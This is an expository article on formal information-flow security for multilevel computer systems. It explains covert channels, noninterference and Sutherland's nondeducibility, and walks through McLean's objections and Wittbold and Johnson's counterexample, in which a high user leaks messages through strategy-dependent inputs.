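# Nondeducibility and its failure against observers who can act on the system

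## What problem was nondeducibility meant to solve?

In 1986 David Sutherland published nondeducibility, a definition of secrecy for computer systems shared by people with different security clearances. Roughly, a system meets the definition if nothing an uncleared user can observe rules out anything a cleared user might have typed. In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson described a system that meets the definition but still lets a cleared user send any message to an uncleared one. They proposed a stronger condition, nondeducibility on strategies.

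Sutherland meant nondeducibility to fix a limitation of noninterference, an older condition that covered leaks missed by rules about who may read which file. Noninterference made sense only for machines whose inputs completely determine their outputs, which excludes many real machines.

### One computer, two clearances

Multilevel security is the problem of letting people with different clearances work on one computer without secrets reaching anyone not cleared for them. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts that some sites avoided the problem by buying computers only for highly classified work, accepting the expense rather than risking a leak. Timesharing, in which many people use one machine at once, promised to be more convenient. Someone with a Secret clearance could work while a colleague handled Top Secret files, and both could use the same programs.

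Military systems have several levels, and compartments within the levels, but two users, one high and one low, are enough to state the problem. The system must keep the high user's information from reaching the low user, while information may travel from low to high.

David Bell and Leonard La Padula gave the most influential early answer at the Mitre Corporation in the 1970s. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates it in modern notation. Every user has a clearance and every file has a classification. Under the "simple security property", a user may observe a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. Under the "star-property", a user without special trust may not alter a file classified below the user's current working level. Together, these rules prevent the low user from reading high files and the high user from writing into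 low ones.

The ban on writing down applies even to honest high users because Bell and La Padula wanted to stop malicious programs from copying classified material into files with lower labels. Such a program is a Trojan horse, which runs with high access but works for a low user. The high user may know nothing about it and may only have started a text editor that somebody else supplied. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that an operating system cannot in general tell whether a program that releases information does so with its user's consent. The ban therefore applies whether or not the user consents. In this threat, the Trojan horse on the high side sends information to the low user or to a program working for the low user.

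### Leaks that the file rules miss

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at Mitre about an experimental security kernel, the core of an operating system that enforces its access rules. Millen had just finished proving that the kernel satisfied the Bell and La Padula model. The kernel's designer then explained how a high process could signal to a low one by using up the disk quota, which the low process could detect. The proof was correct, but the model did not cover the quota.

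The quota was a covert channel, a way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend for communication. Lampson (1973) introduced the term in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asked how a customer could stop a hired program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. The program could encode data in its bill. It could send a stream of bits by opening and closing a file while another program tested whether the file was in use. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that a program running alongside could detect the change in speed. Lampson used "covert" only for channels like the last one, but later writers also use it for the file method.

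Gligor gives an example in which a low user learns a bit from the high side with certainty. On a system with Unix-like commands, a directory classified high can sit inside a low one. The low user may remove the high directory, but removal fails if it still has files in it. A Trojan horse on the high side can therefore send a bit by putting a file in the directory or leaving it empty. The low user then tries to remove the directory, and reads an error message as 1 and success as 0. The low user has read no high file, the Trojan horse has written to no low file, and no other user can garble the bit.

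A shared processor provides another channel. At an agreed moment, the Trojan horse runs to send a 1 or sleeps to send a 0, and the low program can tell which happened because the two programs cannot run at once. Redesigning the directory command would close the first channel but would break programs that rely on it. A redesign would not close the second channel unless the programs stopped sharing the processor.

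To exploit any of this, somebody has to plant a Trojan horse that can find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a cooperating low program without setting off alarms. Millen reports that people wondered for years whether anyone had really tried, until Bob Morris said at a workshop that someone had. Even a slow leak can expose a valuable secret. Millen's example is a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second.

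Bell and La Padula never specified what counts as reading or writing, so one could extend their model's file rules to cover quotas and error messages. But McLean observes in *Security Models and Information Flow* that this also allows one interpretation under which every flow is legal and another under which none is. Engineers who use the model therefore still have to search for covert channels separately, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find all of them in a system of even moderate complexity.

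### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security without listing channels. Their definition concerns only what users type and what users see. The system is a machine that starts in a fixed state. Each command moves it to a next state, and in each state it gives each user one output. Take any history of commands, with a note of who issued each one, and delete everything the high user did. The low user's output must stay the same:

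out(low, *I*) = out(low, purge(*I*)), for every history *I*.

Noninterference requires that out(low, *I*) = out(low, purge(*I*)) for every history *I*, where out(low, *I*) is what the low user sees after *I*, and purge(*I*) is *I* with the high commands removed. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes this as an experiment in which the low user issues a command, looks at the result, and tries to work out whether the machine has processed the full history or the purged one. Because the equation must hold for every history, it covers every series of commands the low user might try.

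In a toy version of Millen's disk quota example, a disk has one free block. Either user may take it, and whoever holds it may give it back. The low user's screen shows "free" or "full". If the high user takes the block, the low screen shows "full". Purging the high user's commands removes that single command, which leaves the machine in its starting state with the low screen showing "free". The two outputs differ, so the machine fails noninterference. A Trojan horse can use this difference to leak data by taking the block to send a 1 and leaving it free to send a 0.

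Now suppose each user has a private block, and the low screen shows only the state of the low block. If the high user takes a block, the low user takes one, and the high user then gives the first one back, the low screen shows "full". Purging leaves only the low user's command, and the screen again shows "full". The machine passes because only low commands ever affect the low block, so purging never changes the low screen, whatever the history. However, closing a channel by dividing up a resource usually wastes some of it, and this machine wastes space whenever one user needs two blocks and the other needs none.

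Noninterference protects high *input*. McLean points out that a machine can generate a secret itself, such as a cryptographic key computed from a low user's seed. If it shows the key to the low user, the equation still holds, because there was no high command to delete. Anyone using the definition has to assume that secrets enter the system through the high user's commands. Nondeducibility also protects high input and needs the same assumption.

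### When the same inputs give different outputs

The equation assumes that out(low, *I*) has a single value, which requires the machine to be deterministic, so that the same history always produces the same output. Suppose a machine ignores the high user and shows the low user the result of a coin toss. It may show heads when run with some high commands and tails when run without them, even though the high user had no effect on the result. Strictly, the equation is undefined for this machine, because *I* does not determine a single output. If we apply it anyway by comparing the two runs, it wrongly fails a harmless machine.

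Machines of this kind are common. Some use randomness on purpose, to generate keys or to frustrate covert channels. Millen describes a technique called fuzzy time, in which the system adds small random errors to its own clock to blur timing signals, and a device from the Naval Research Laboratory that inserts random delays into the acknowledgements going from high to low. Both make a system safer, but the 1982 equation does not apply to systems that use them.

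Scheduling has the same effect without a deliberate coin flip. When programs share a processor, the order in which they run depends on interrupts and disk delays that are not in the list of users' commands. A design can also be nondeterministic because it is unfinished. A specification for a mail system may require that every message arrive but leave the order open, so one set of inputs is compatible with several outputs until somebody writes the code. Unfinished designs matter because Goguen and Meseguer themselves suggested checking security on a high-level specification first, then checking that the real machine implements it.

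An obvious patch is to require that the set of outputs the low user might see after a history equal the set possible after the purged history. This handles the coin toss, but it considers one output at a time, so it misses leaks that appear only when outputs are combined. Suppose the system shows the low user a random bit, and a moment later shows the exclusive-or of that bit with a bit the high user typed (1 if the two differ, 0 if they match). Each output may be 0 or 1 whatever the high user types, but the low user can recover the high user's bit by taking the exclusive-or of the two outputs.

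So we need to compare the low user's whole view, which is everything that user has seen and done in a run of the system, in order. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, write a view as a list that alternates between the user's observations and the user's own actions, starting with an observation. Other users' actions affect the view only through what the user observes.

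### Runs as possible worlds

Sutherland proposed treating each complete run of the system, with everything that every user typed and saw, as a possible world. The low user knows how the system works, and so knows which runs are possible but not which one is actual. The low user's view rules out every run in which that view would have been different. If a sequence of high inputs that was possible beforehand appears in none of the remaining runs, the low user can deduce that the high user did not type it. In the shared-disk machine, a low user who has typed nothing and sees "full" can rule out every run in which the high user was idle.

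For a deterministic machine with one high and one low user, nondeducibility is equivalent to noninterference. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* sketch the reason. If deleting high inputs never changes what the low user sees, then every high input sequence fits the same low view and none can be ruled out. Conversely, if the low user can never rule out any high input sequence, they can't rule out that the high user did nothing. When the high user is idle, a deterministic machine produces only one low view for a given series of low commands, so that must be the view the low user actually has.

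Noninterference and nondeducibility can give different results when a system involves chance. In the slides' example, one high user types a message in bits, a second high user supplies a string of random bits, and the low user receives the exclusive-or of the two. Removing the first user's message, which then counts as all zeros, can change the bits the low user receives, so noninterference fails. But a low user who receives a 1 cannot tell whether the message bit was 1 and the random bit 0, or the other way round. The low user cannot rule out any message, so nondeducibility holds, as it should for a good cipher.

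Unfortunately, a bad system also passes. If the second user's bits are 0 ninety-nine times in a hundred, the low user can read the message almost perfectly, but every message remains possible, so the system still passes. Definitions of this kind are possibilistic, meaning that they depend only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. McLean warned against underestimating the drawbacks of ignoring likelihood.

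Reasoning about possible runs also goes wrong if the system restricts what users may type. McLean imagines a low user who enters a number, which the system displays to a high user, who must then enter a different number. A low user who typed 7 knows that the high user did not type 7. This is a leak under the possible-worlds test, although the only real flow of information was from low to high. The usual remedy is to consider only input-enabled systems, which accept every input in every state. An input-enabled version of McLean's system would accept 7 from the high user and display an error message on the high screen, so the low user could not rule out any high input.

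## What exactly does nondeducibility require?

Sutherland introduced nondeducibility in "A Model of Information", published in NIST's *Proceedings of the 9th National Computer Security Conference* (1986). According to McLean, Sutherland formulated it using model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, and Purdue University's lecture slides restate it using only sets and functions, which makes it easier to work with.

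The definition starts with a general test of whether one fact about a run can rule out another, without reference to users or clearances. It then applies this test to two facts: what the low user has seen and done, and what the high user has typed.

### Which values can occur together

Let W be the set of possible worlds, with one world for each complete run of the system. An information function assigns each world a value, such as everything on the low user's screen, the number of files on the disk, or the third key the high user pressed. Someone who learns that a function f₁ has the value x can rule out exactly those worlds where f₁ has a different value.

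Information flows from f₁ to f₂ if some value of f₁ excludes some value of f₂. In full, there is flow if we can find a world w, and a value z that f₂ takes somewhere in W, such that

f₂(w′) ≠ z for every world w′ with f₁(w′) = f₁(w).

Information flows between f₁ and f₂ in both directions or in neither. The order in the phrase "from f₁ to f₂" therefore doesn't matter, though it may look backwards because the person who knows f₁ is learning about f₂.

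One roll of a die gives six possible worlds. Let f₁ be whether the number is odd or even, and f₂ whether it is a six. Information flows from f₁ to f₂ because an odd number cannot be a six. An even number may or may not be a six, but one value of f₁ that excludes a value of f₂ is enough. Now let f₂ be whether the number is at most three. An odd number can be at most three (1 or 3) or higher (5), and so can an even number (2, or 4 and 6), so there is no flow. Learning that the number is odd makes a low number more likely, but the test depends only on which values are possible.

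In general, there is no flow exactly when every value of f₁ occurs together with every value of f₂ in some world. To prove this, first suppose there is no flow, and pick any value x of f₁ and any value z of f₂. Some world w has f₁(w) = x. Since learning x does not exclude z, some world w′ has f₁(w′) = x and f₂(w′) = z. Conversely, suppose every pair of values occurs together. If someone learns that f₁ has the value x, then for any value z of f₂, some world has both x and z, so learning x has not excluded z.

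Nondeducibility is symmetric because "every pair of values occurs together" means the same thing if we swap the two functions. So if no value of f₁ excludes a value of f₂, then no value of f₂ excludes a value of f₁. With the die, "odd" excludes "six", and someone who learns that the roll was a six can likewise rule out "odd".

It helps to picture a grid with a row for each value of f₁ and a column for each value of f₂. Mark a cell if some world has both values. The test is whether any cell is empty, and an empty cell is an exclusion whether we read along its row or down its column. Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues (2026), in *Violet*, use this form of the definition to verify programs. If S is the set of states a program can end in, they require

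S = π_H(S) × π_L(S),

where π_H(S) is the set of high values that occur, π_L(S) is the set of low outputs that occur, and × forms every pair.

One of their programs copies a secret number h into a variable v, then outputs the remainder when h + v is divided by 2. Since h + v is twice h, the output is always 0. The grid has a single row with no gaps, so the program passes even though its code reads the secret. If the program sets v to 0 instead, it outputs the last bit of h. An output of 0 occurs only with even secrets and an output of 1 only with odd ones, so half the grid is empty.

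A program can also fail nondeducibility because of only some of its outputs. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of slides for another course, includes a program with two secret whole numbers, x and y. It outputs 2y if x is positive and 3y otherwise. A low user who sees 6 cannot tell whether x is positive, because y could be 3 or 2, but one who sees 2 knows that x is positive, because 2 is not a multiple of 3.

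### Choosing the two functions

To turn the test into a security condition, let f₁ be the low user's view and f₂ the sequence of high inputs. The system is secure if every possible low view is compatible with every possible high input sequence. According to Guttman and Rowe's *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2014), Sutherland chose to let the observer see both inputs and outputs but to require the system to hide only inputs. In systems with more than two levels, Sutherland's observer also sees the outputs of every level that may send it information.

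Whether nondeducibility holds depends on how much f₂ covers. Suppose a program has secret integers x and y and shows the low user x + y. The sum rules out no value of x, because some y will always make up the difference, and it rules out no value of y for the same reason. But it does rule out some pairs of values. If the sum is 5, for example, x and y cannot both be 1.

Similarly, the cipher that combines one high user's message with another's random bits passes if f₂ is the message alone, but fails if f₂ also includes the random bits, because a low user who receives a 1 can rule out the case where the message bit and the random bit are both 0. To make such a cipher pass, we have to leave the random bits out of what the system must hide, for example by treating them as generated by the system.

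Neither function includes what the high user *sees*. A low view is compatible with a high input sequence if at least one run contains both, whatever the high user's screen shows in that run. Guttman and Rowe point out that other users may receive different outputs in this run than in the actual one.

The low user's own inputs belong in the view. When a program checks a guess against a secret password, the answer "no match" alone excludes no password, since the guess could have been anything. But a low user who also knows the guess can rule out that password. All working password checkers therefore fail nondeducibility, even though nobody would want to ban them.

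To allow for deliberate releases of this kind, Ascari and colleagues group the possible runs by the value that the policy lets the program release, then require the grid to have no gaps within each group. Suppose the policy allows the release of the last two bits of a secret number, and the program outputs only the last bit. Over all runs, each output excludes half the secrets. But among runs that agree on the last two bits, the output is always the same, so it excludes no more secrets. A program that output the last three bits would fail, because each output would exclude half the secrets in its group. If the policy allows no release, all runs fall into one group, and the condition is the same as Sutherland's.

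### Systems with a shared clock

McLean notes that in Sutherland's version, a sequence records the values that appeared at an input or output, in order, but not how long each one lasted. A low user who can time the system's responses may therefore learn more than the recorded view contains. Cassez and colleagues adapted the definition to synchronous systems, in which all users share a clock and know how many steps have passed. At each step, the high and low users act simultaneously, without seeing each other's actions. The system then moves to a next state, of which several may be possible, and each user makes an observation.

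The shared clock creates a small problem for the general test. A low user who has acted three times knows that the high user has also acted three times, and so can rule out all high input sequences of other lengths. Halpern and O'Neill note that in a synchronous system the low user can always rule out high states from a different time. If W contained runs of all lengths, every synchronous system would fail the test.

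The remedy is to compare only runs of the same length. Write A_H for the set of actions available to the high user, and |v| for the number of actions in a low view v. Let K_L(v) be the set of high action sequences that occur in runs where the low user has the view v. Cassez and colleagues call a system secure if

K_L(v) = A_H^|v|, for every low view v that can occur.

The right-hand side is the set of *all* high action sequences of length |v|. With two possible actions and three steps, it has eight members, and a low view of three steps must be compatible with all eight. The low user can then deduce only how many actions the high user took. This is Sutherland's test applied separately to the runs of each length. It relies on the system being input-enabled, because otherwise some of the sequences might never occur in any run.

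A shared printer is an example with few enough runs to list. In a single step, the high user and the low user each either send a page (1) or send nothing (0). If only one of them sends a page, it prints. If both do, the system picks one page to print and tells the other user that the printer is busy. The low screen starts blank and stays blank if the low user sends nothing. This printer has five possible runs. A second printer works the same way, except that it sometimes gives a false alarm, telling the low user it is busy when the high user has sent nothing. This adds a sixth run.

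| High input | Low input | Low screen afterwards | First printer | Printer with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | possible | possible |
| 1 | 0 | blank | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | printed | possible | possible |
| 1 | 1 | printed | possible | possible |
| 1 | 1 | busy | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | busy | impossible | possible |

In this example A_H is {0, 1}, so each low view must be compatible with both high inputs. On the first printer, a low user who sends nothing and sees a blank screen cannot tell what the high user did. Neither can a low user whose page prints. But a low user who sees "busy" knows that the high user sent a page. For that view K_L is {1}, so the first printer fails nondeducibility, even though the low user learns nothing about the high input in the other four of its five runs.

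On the second printer, all three views, including "busy", are compatible with both high inputs, so the printer passes. It passes however rare the false alarms are, as long as they can happen. An engineer who removed them would make a secure system insecure just by taking away a possible run.

If the users repeat this for two steps, and the second printer can give a false alarm at either step or both, there are 36 runs. Every low view is then compatible with all four high sequences (00, 01, 10 and 11). If the printer can give at most one false alarm per session, a low user who sees "busy" twice can rule out 00, because that sequence would need two false alarms. The definition covers whole sequences because checking each step separately would miss this leak. The high user might still have sent nothing at the first step, or nothing at the second.

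In all these examples, the low user draws conclusions from a view, and the high user is not trying to help. Cassez and colleagues consider the definition appropriate if we can trust the high side not to signal deliberately and if the high user is equally likely to behave in any possible way. A Trojan horse on the high side would break the first assumption.

### Sharing or flow?

McLean objected in 1990 that the general test detects shared information, not flow. He restated the condition in terms of probabilities. For any high values H and low values L,

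if p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0, then p(H | L) > 0.

The condition means that if H and L can each occur, H can still occur when L has. Since p(H | L) p(L) = p(L | H) p(H), it also guarantees that p(L | H) > 0, so it is symmetric. But security between levels is not symmetric, because information is allowed to flow from low to high. McLean thought the test better suited to compartments, such as two secret projects where neither team should learn about the other.

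A system can fail nondeducibility even when information flows only from low to high, which the policy allows. Suppose the system records every low command in a log that only the high user can read, and f₂ covers everything on the high side, including the log. An entry recording that the low user deleted a file can never occur together with a low view in which the low user did nothing, so the grid has an empty cell and the system fails.

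Sutherland's security condition avoids this because f₂ covers only high inputs. The log is an output to the high user, so the comparison leaves it out. Anything the high user types is compatible with anything the low user does, so the system passes. If we swap the users, the *high* view does exclude some *low* inputs, because the high user can read the log. Protecting high inputs from the low user and protecting low inputs from the high user involve different pairs of functions, and the result for one pair does not settle the other.

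Halpern and O'Neill defend Sutherland on these grounds. Their strongest condition, total secrecy, protects everything in the high user's state and is symmetric. They consider it too strong for almost any real system, partly because it would stop the high user from seeing anything the low user does. A weaker version protects only a chosen part of the high state and need not be symmetric between two users. Guttman and Rowe likewise attribute the asymmetry to the fact that the system hides only inputs, while the observer sees both inputs and outputs.

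I think this answers the objection as it applies to the security condition. McLean himself acknowledged that nondeducibility accommodates a two-way notion of flow by limiting what it compares. But leaving out high outputs has a drawback.

### Secrets that nobody typed

Nondeducibility, like noninterference, does not itself protect high outputs, so a key generator could show its keys to the low user and still satisfy it. McLean also gives the example of systems that analyse sensor data from space, or marketing data, which can turn public input into valuable results because the value comes from the processing. The developers of a secure system called LOCK added a separate set of access rules to their noninterference model to address this problem.

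Including high outputs in f₂ could fix this, but it would bring back the problem with the audit log. A similar problem arose with generalized noninterference, McCullough's extension of noninterference to nondeterministic systems. Guttman and Nadel, and McLean and Meadows, extended it further to protect high outputs. McLean then described a harmless system that violates both extensions. The system writes each low output to a high audit file before showing it to the low user, so that the user cannot crash the system before it records the event. The low output can appear only if the high output already has, so the two are correlated. But the high record does not influence what the low user sees, since both come from the same low activity.

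McLean proposed counting programs as inputs. If running the key generator counts as a high input, then every secret the system produces depends on a high input, and protecting inputs may be enough. Audit records made from low data need no protection, because no high program produced them. However, this changes what "high" means. A published program would count as high if its results need protection, perhaps only because running it takes a lot of computation. Somebody would have to decide which of the system's programs turn public data into secrets, and the definition would not help them decide.

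### Inputs that the system refuses

McLean's other objection is that nondeducibility rules out the harmless system that makes the high user pick a different number from the low user's. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, that system fails because it allows only six of the nine possible pairs, which leaves three cells of the grid empty.

Making the system input-enabled fills those cells, because the high user can then *type* the low user's number, even though the system rejects it. The rule still guarantees that the high user's *final* number is different, so the low user still knows this. The system passes because f₂ records the keys the high user pressed, including rejected attempts, not the number the system accepted.

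McLean accepted that there might be other good reasons to require input-enabled systems, but argued that a definition of information flow should not impose the requirement. The requirement also makes more work for designers, who have to specify a response to every input in every state and check that the low user can learn nothing from the response. If rejecting a repeated number also delayed the low user's next prompt, for example, the low user could learn about the error from the delay. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, contrasts the requirement with a style of specification in which the designer states which inputs the environment may supply and does not have to consider what happens if it supplies others.

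### McLean's alternative

McLean's own proposal, which he called the Flow Model, uses time to tell the two directions apart. What is on the high side *now* may depend on what was on the low side *earlier*, but not the other way round. Roughly, the model requires

p(low now | high before, low before) = p(low now | low before).

Here "before" means the whole history up to the present. If someone already knows the complete low history, also learning the complete high history should not help them predict what appears next on the low side.

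The Flow Model allows an ordinary audit log, because the log entry comes after the low command. For the same reason, it allows the high user's choice of number to depend on the low user's earlier choice. It does not require the system to accept repeated numbers. Nondeducibility would allow systems that only make some high inputs more likely than others, but the Flow Model rejects them because it compares probabilities.

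The system that writes its audit file first is a harder case. McLean's first version of the Flow Model used only the previous step and wrongly rejected this system, because the audit file at one moment predicts the low file at the next. Using the whole history may solve the problem, since earlier low activity may already be enough to predict both files. But the model can separate influence from harmless correlation only if the recorded histories contain enough information, and McLean left open whether they always do.

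## How can a secret leak when no observation rules out any input?

Nondeducibility relates what the low user sees to what the high user types, but does not account for what the high user sees. In Wittbold and Johnson's 1990 counterexample, the system shows the high user a random bit, then uses that bit to scramble the high user's next input before passing it to the low user. The low user cannot tell what the high user typed, because they don't know the random bit. But the high user does know it, and can send the low user any message by choosing the input that scrambles to that message.

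According to *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* (Clark and Hunt, 2008), the original example was a state machine whose users share a clock. Later papers restated it in several forms, and *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* (O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong) turned it into a short program, which is easier to follow. In every version, the high user acts and the low user only listens.

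### One round of the program

Call the two users High and Low. Either may be a person or a program. High can use only the high channel and Low only the low channel, and neither can look at the program's variables. The program repeats four steps forever:

1. Pick a bit x, either 0 or 1, in a way that no user can predict.
2. Show x to High.
3. Read a bit y from High.
4. Send x XOR y to Low.

XOR is exclusive-or. The program always accepts any whole number from High and uses only whether it is odd or even, so we need to consider only 0 and 1. Low types nothing, so Low's view is just the list of bits received.

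One round has four possible runs:

| x, shown to High | y, typed by High | Bit sent to Low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Low receives 0, High may have typed 0 (the top row) or 1 (the bottom row). If Low receives 1, High may again have typed either bit (the two middle rows). Each low output is compatible with each high input, so one round of the program satisfies nondeducibility.

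Checking single rounds is not enough, because some leaks appear only over a whole session. Suppose Low has received the bits l₁, …, lₙ, and take any sequence of high inputs y₁, …, yₙ. If the program picks xᵢ = lᵢ XOR yᵢ in each round, Low receives xᵢ XOR yᵢ = lᵢ, so the run contains both sequences. The program can pick any sequence of bits for x, so this run is possible, and Low can never rule out any sequence of inputs. In three rounds, for example, there are eight possible low views and eight possible input sequences, and each of the 64 pairs occurs in exactly one of the program's 64 runs.

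Halpern and O'Neill use the same construction for a version with a shared clock. They combine Low's part of one run with High's inputs from another, then fill in whatever High must have seen to make the two consistent.

### Sending a message

Suppose High wants to send Low a bit z. High waits to see x, then types y = z XOR x. Low receives

x XOR y = x XOR (z XOR x) = z,

because taking the exclusive-or with the same bit twice has no effect. In other words, High types z unchanged if the screen shows 0, and flips it if the screen shows 1. The program then flips it back.

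Here High sends the message 1011 in two sessions in which the program happens to pick different bits:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Session A:** x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High types | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low receives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Session B:** x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High types | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low receives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

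Low cannot tell whether High typed 1101, as in session A, 0111, as in session B, or any of the other fourteen four-bit sequences. Low has therefore learned nothing about High's inputs, as nondeducibility requires, but has still received the whole message without error.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that the message z never enters the program. It is not the initial value of any variable, and High never types it. A Trojan horse on the high side might have read it from a classified file and kept it in its own memory. Noninterference and nondeducibility both rely on secrets entering the system through high inputs, which does not happen here. Halpern and O'Neill write that what High types may be "completely divorced" from the message. If the program picks x by tossing a fair coin, the bits High types are also random, and someone who recorded only High's keystrokes could not recover the message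 from them.

The program is a faulty version of the one-time pad, a cipher that hides each bit of a message with a fresh random bit, called a pad bit. It is faulty because High knows each pad bit before typing and can cancel the encryption in advance.

Showing x to High makes this possible, and the security policy allows it. Information may flow from low to high, and a random bit from the system is not a secret to be kept from High. But O'Neill and colleagues show that if x is a fair coin toss, deleting the line that shows x to High makes the program secure. Security here therefore depends on what High sees, although the policy restricts only what Low sees.

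Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, worry about High senders that are Trojan horses rather than people, since people with clearances who wanted to leak secrets could more easily "pass notes in the park". The Trojan horses are in software that nobody has checked because checking every component would cost too much. Gray and Syverson assume the worst case, in which all the programs on the high side and the low side are Trojan horses that cooperate and are written with knowledge of how the system works. The attack needs only one exclusive-or per bit, so a Trojan horse could easily carry it out. Clark and Hunt add that a system can also cause an honest user to leak a secret this way unknowingly.

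### Would probabilities help?

Nondeducibility is possibilistic and ignores how likely each input is, so the leak might come from differences in likelihood. The cipher whose random bits are nearly always 0 leaks this way.

But Wittbold and Johnson's leak also works with a fair coin. Gray and Syverson consider a clocked version in which each pad bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and appears on High's screen one tick before it is used. If High's inputs are a list written before the run starts, Low receives 0 and 1 with equal probability at every tick, whatever the list contains. Low's bits carry no information about the list, even statistically.

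This system would still pass if we strengthened nondeducibility to require that no low view make any fixed sequence of inputs more or less likely. The stronger condition would reject the biased cipher, but it covers only inputs that High chooses in advance, and the attack requires High to choose each input after looking at the screen.

### The same runs in a different order

Clark and Hunt show that timing matters with a second program that differs from the leaking one only in the order of its steps. It picks x, reads y from High, and *then* shows x to High and sends x XOR y to Low. The possible combinations of x, y and the low output are the same four as before, so the table of runs also describes this program, and it satisfies nondeducibility for the same reason.

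However, High cannot use this program to send a message. To make Low receive a 1, High has to type the opposite of x, but High must type before seeing x. If x is a fair coin toss, Low receives a 1 half the time whatever High types. Earlier rounds do not help, because the program picks a new unpredictable bit in each round.

The same conclusion holds without probabilities. Low might receive any sequence of bits l₁, …, lₙ, whatever rule High uses to choose inputs. High's choice of yᵢ in each round cannot depend on xᵢ, so whatever High types, the program may have picked xᵢ = lᵢ XOR yᵢ. In the leaking program yᵢ can depend on xᵢ, so if High sends a 1 by always typing the opposite of the screen, no choice of xᵢ makes Low receive a 0.

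After each round of the harmless program, High knows both x and y, so High can work out which bit Low received. Both then know the same random bit, but High did not choose it, so High cannot use it to send a message.

Nondeducibility cannot distinguish these two programs because it depends only on which high inputs occur together with which low views, and those pairs are the same for both. The programs differ in what High knows when typing, which is not part of the high input sequence or the low view.

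A repair to the definition has to account for how High's inputs depend on what High has seen. Protecting High's screen as well as High's inputs does not distinguish the leaking program from the harmless one. Halpern and O'Neill discuss a condition of this kind called separability, which requires every low view to be compatible with every possible record of what High typed and saw. The leaking program fails separability because a low user who receives a 1 can rule out the case in which High saw 0 and typed 0, but the harmless program fails for the same reason. Separability also brings back the problem with the audit log.

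### The leak as a state machine

Cassez and colleagues give a version with a shared clock that is small enough to check completely. At every step, High must choose action 0 or 1. Low must also act at every step, but it has only one action, also called 0, so it cannot influence the machine.

The machine has five states, s₀ to s₄, and starts in s₀ with both screens showing 0. Its first two steps correspond to one round of the program:

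- At the first step the machine moves to s₁ or s₂, and High's action does not affect which. High's screen shows 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Low's screen shows 0 in both, so only High can tell the two states apart.
- At the second step the machine takes the exclusive-or of High's current screen and High's action. If the result is 0 it moves to s₃, where Low sees 0. If the result is 1 it moves to s₄, where Low sees 1. After that it stays where it is, whatever anyone does.

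High's screen after the first step corresponds to x, and High's second action to y. High's first action has no effect and is included only because the clock requires one.

After two steps, only two low views are possible, 00000 and 00001 (alternating observations and actions), which differ only in Low's last observation. Low can see 00000 if the machine went through s₁ and High's second action was 0, or if it went through s₂ and High's second action was 1. In either case, High's first action could have been 0 or 1, so 00000 is compatible with all four high action sequences (00, 01, 10 and 11). The same is true of 00001, with s₁ and s₂ swapped. Low learns nothing more from later steps, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility.

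Now let High follow a strategy, a rule that fixes High's next input as a function of High's view so far. At the second step the only useful thing in that view is the current screen, and there are four ways to respond to it:

| High's second action | Last bit Low sees if the machine went through s₁ | Last bit Low sees if it went through s₂ | Possible low views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 00000 and 00001 |
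| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 00000 and 00001 |
| Same as the screen | 0 | 0 | 00000 only |
| Opposite of the screen | 1 | 1 | 00001 only |

The bottom two rows show the two strategies that Cassez and colleagues use. High sends a 0 by copying the screen and a 1 by doing the opposite. High does not control whether the machine goes through s₁ or s₂, but each strategy produces the same low view on both routes. A designer could repeat the structure to let High send a message of any length.

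The strategies in the top two rows are blind, meaning that High plays a fixed sequence of inputs whatever the screen shows. Low cannot distinguish them because both allow the same low views. Nondeducibility requires only that each low view be compatible with each fixed sequence, so checking it reveals only differences between blind strategies, and this machine has no such differences.

The table also shows how High sends the message. Under a blind strategy, Low might see either bit. By responding to the screen, High prevents one of these outcomes. The effect is like removing the printer's false alarms, except that the machine still allows all its runs. High's strategy avoids the runs that would give Low the wrong bit.

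### The faulty step

Clark and Hunt separate two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that everything Low sees is consistent with every possible high input, and the second is that High cannot send Low a message.

The second requirement implies the first. If some low view rules out some high input, High can signal by choosing inputs. On the printer without false alarms, for instance, High can send a page and hope that Low sees "busy". The signal may not get through, but when it does, Low learns that High sent a page.

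The converse seems just as obvious. High can affect the system only by typing, and Low's view is compatible with everything High could have typed. It seems to follow that Low can learn nothing about what High typed, and therefore nothing about any message High was trying to send.

Everything before the last sentence is true of Wittbold and Johnson's system. The last step fails because it assumes that High's inputs alone carry the message, so that Low must learn something about them to read it. High actually encodes the message in the relation between x, the bit on High's screen, and y, the bit High types. High types the opposite of x to send a 1 and x itself to send a 0. Low receives x XOR y, which reveals whether the two bits differ without revealing either of them.

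We can see this by putting the message into Sutherland's general test. With Low's output in the rows and High's input y in the columns, every cell of the grid contains a possible run. Now replace y with z, and include only runs in which High uses the code:

| | High is sending 0 | High is sending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low receives 0 | possible | impossible |
| Low receives 1 | impossible | possible |

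Half of this grid is empty, so each low output rules out one of the two messages. The general test detects the leak if we apply it to the message instead of the inputs.

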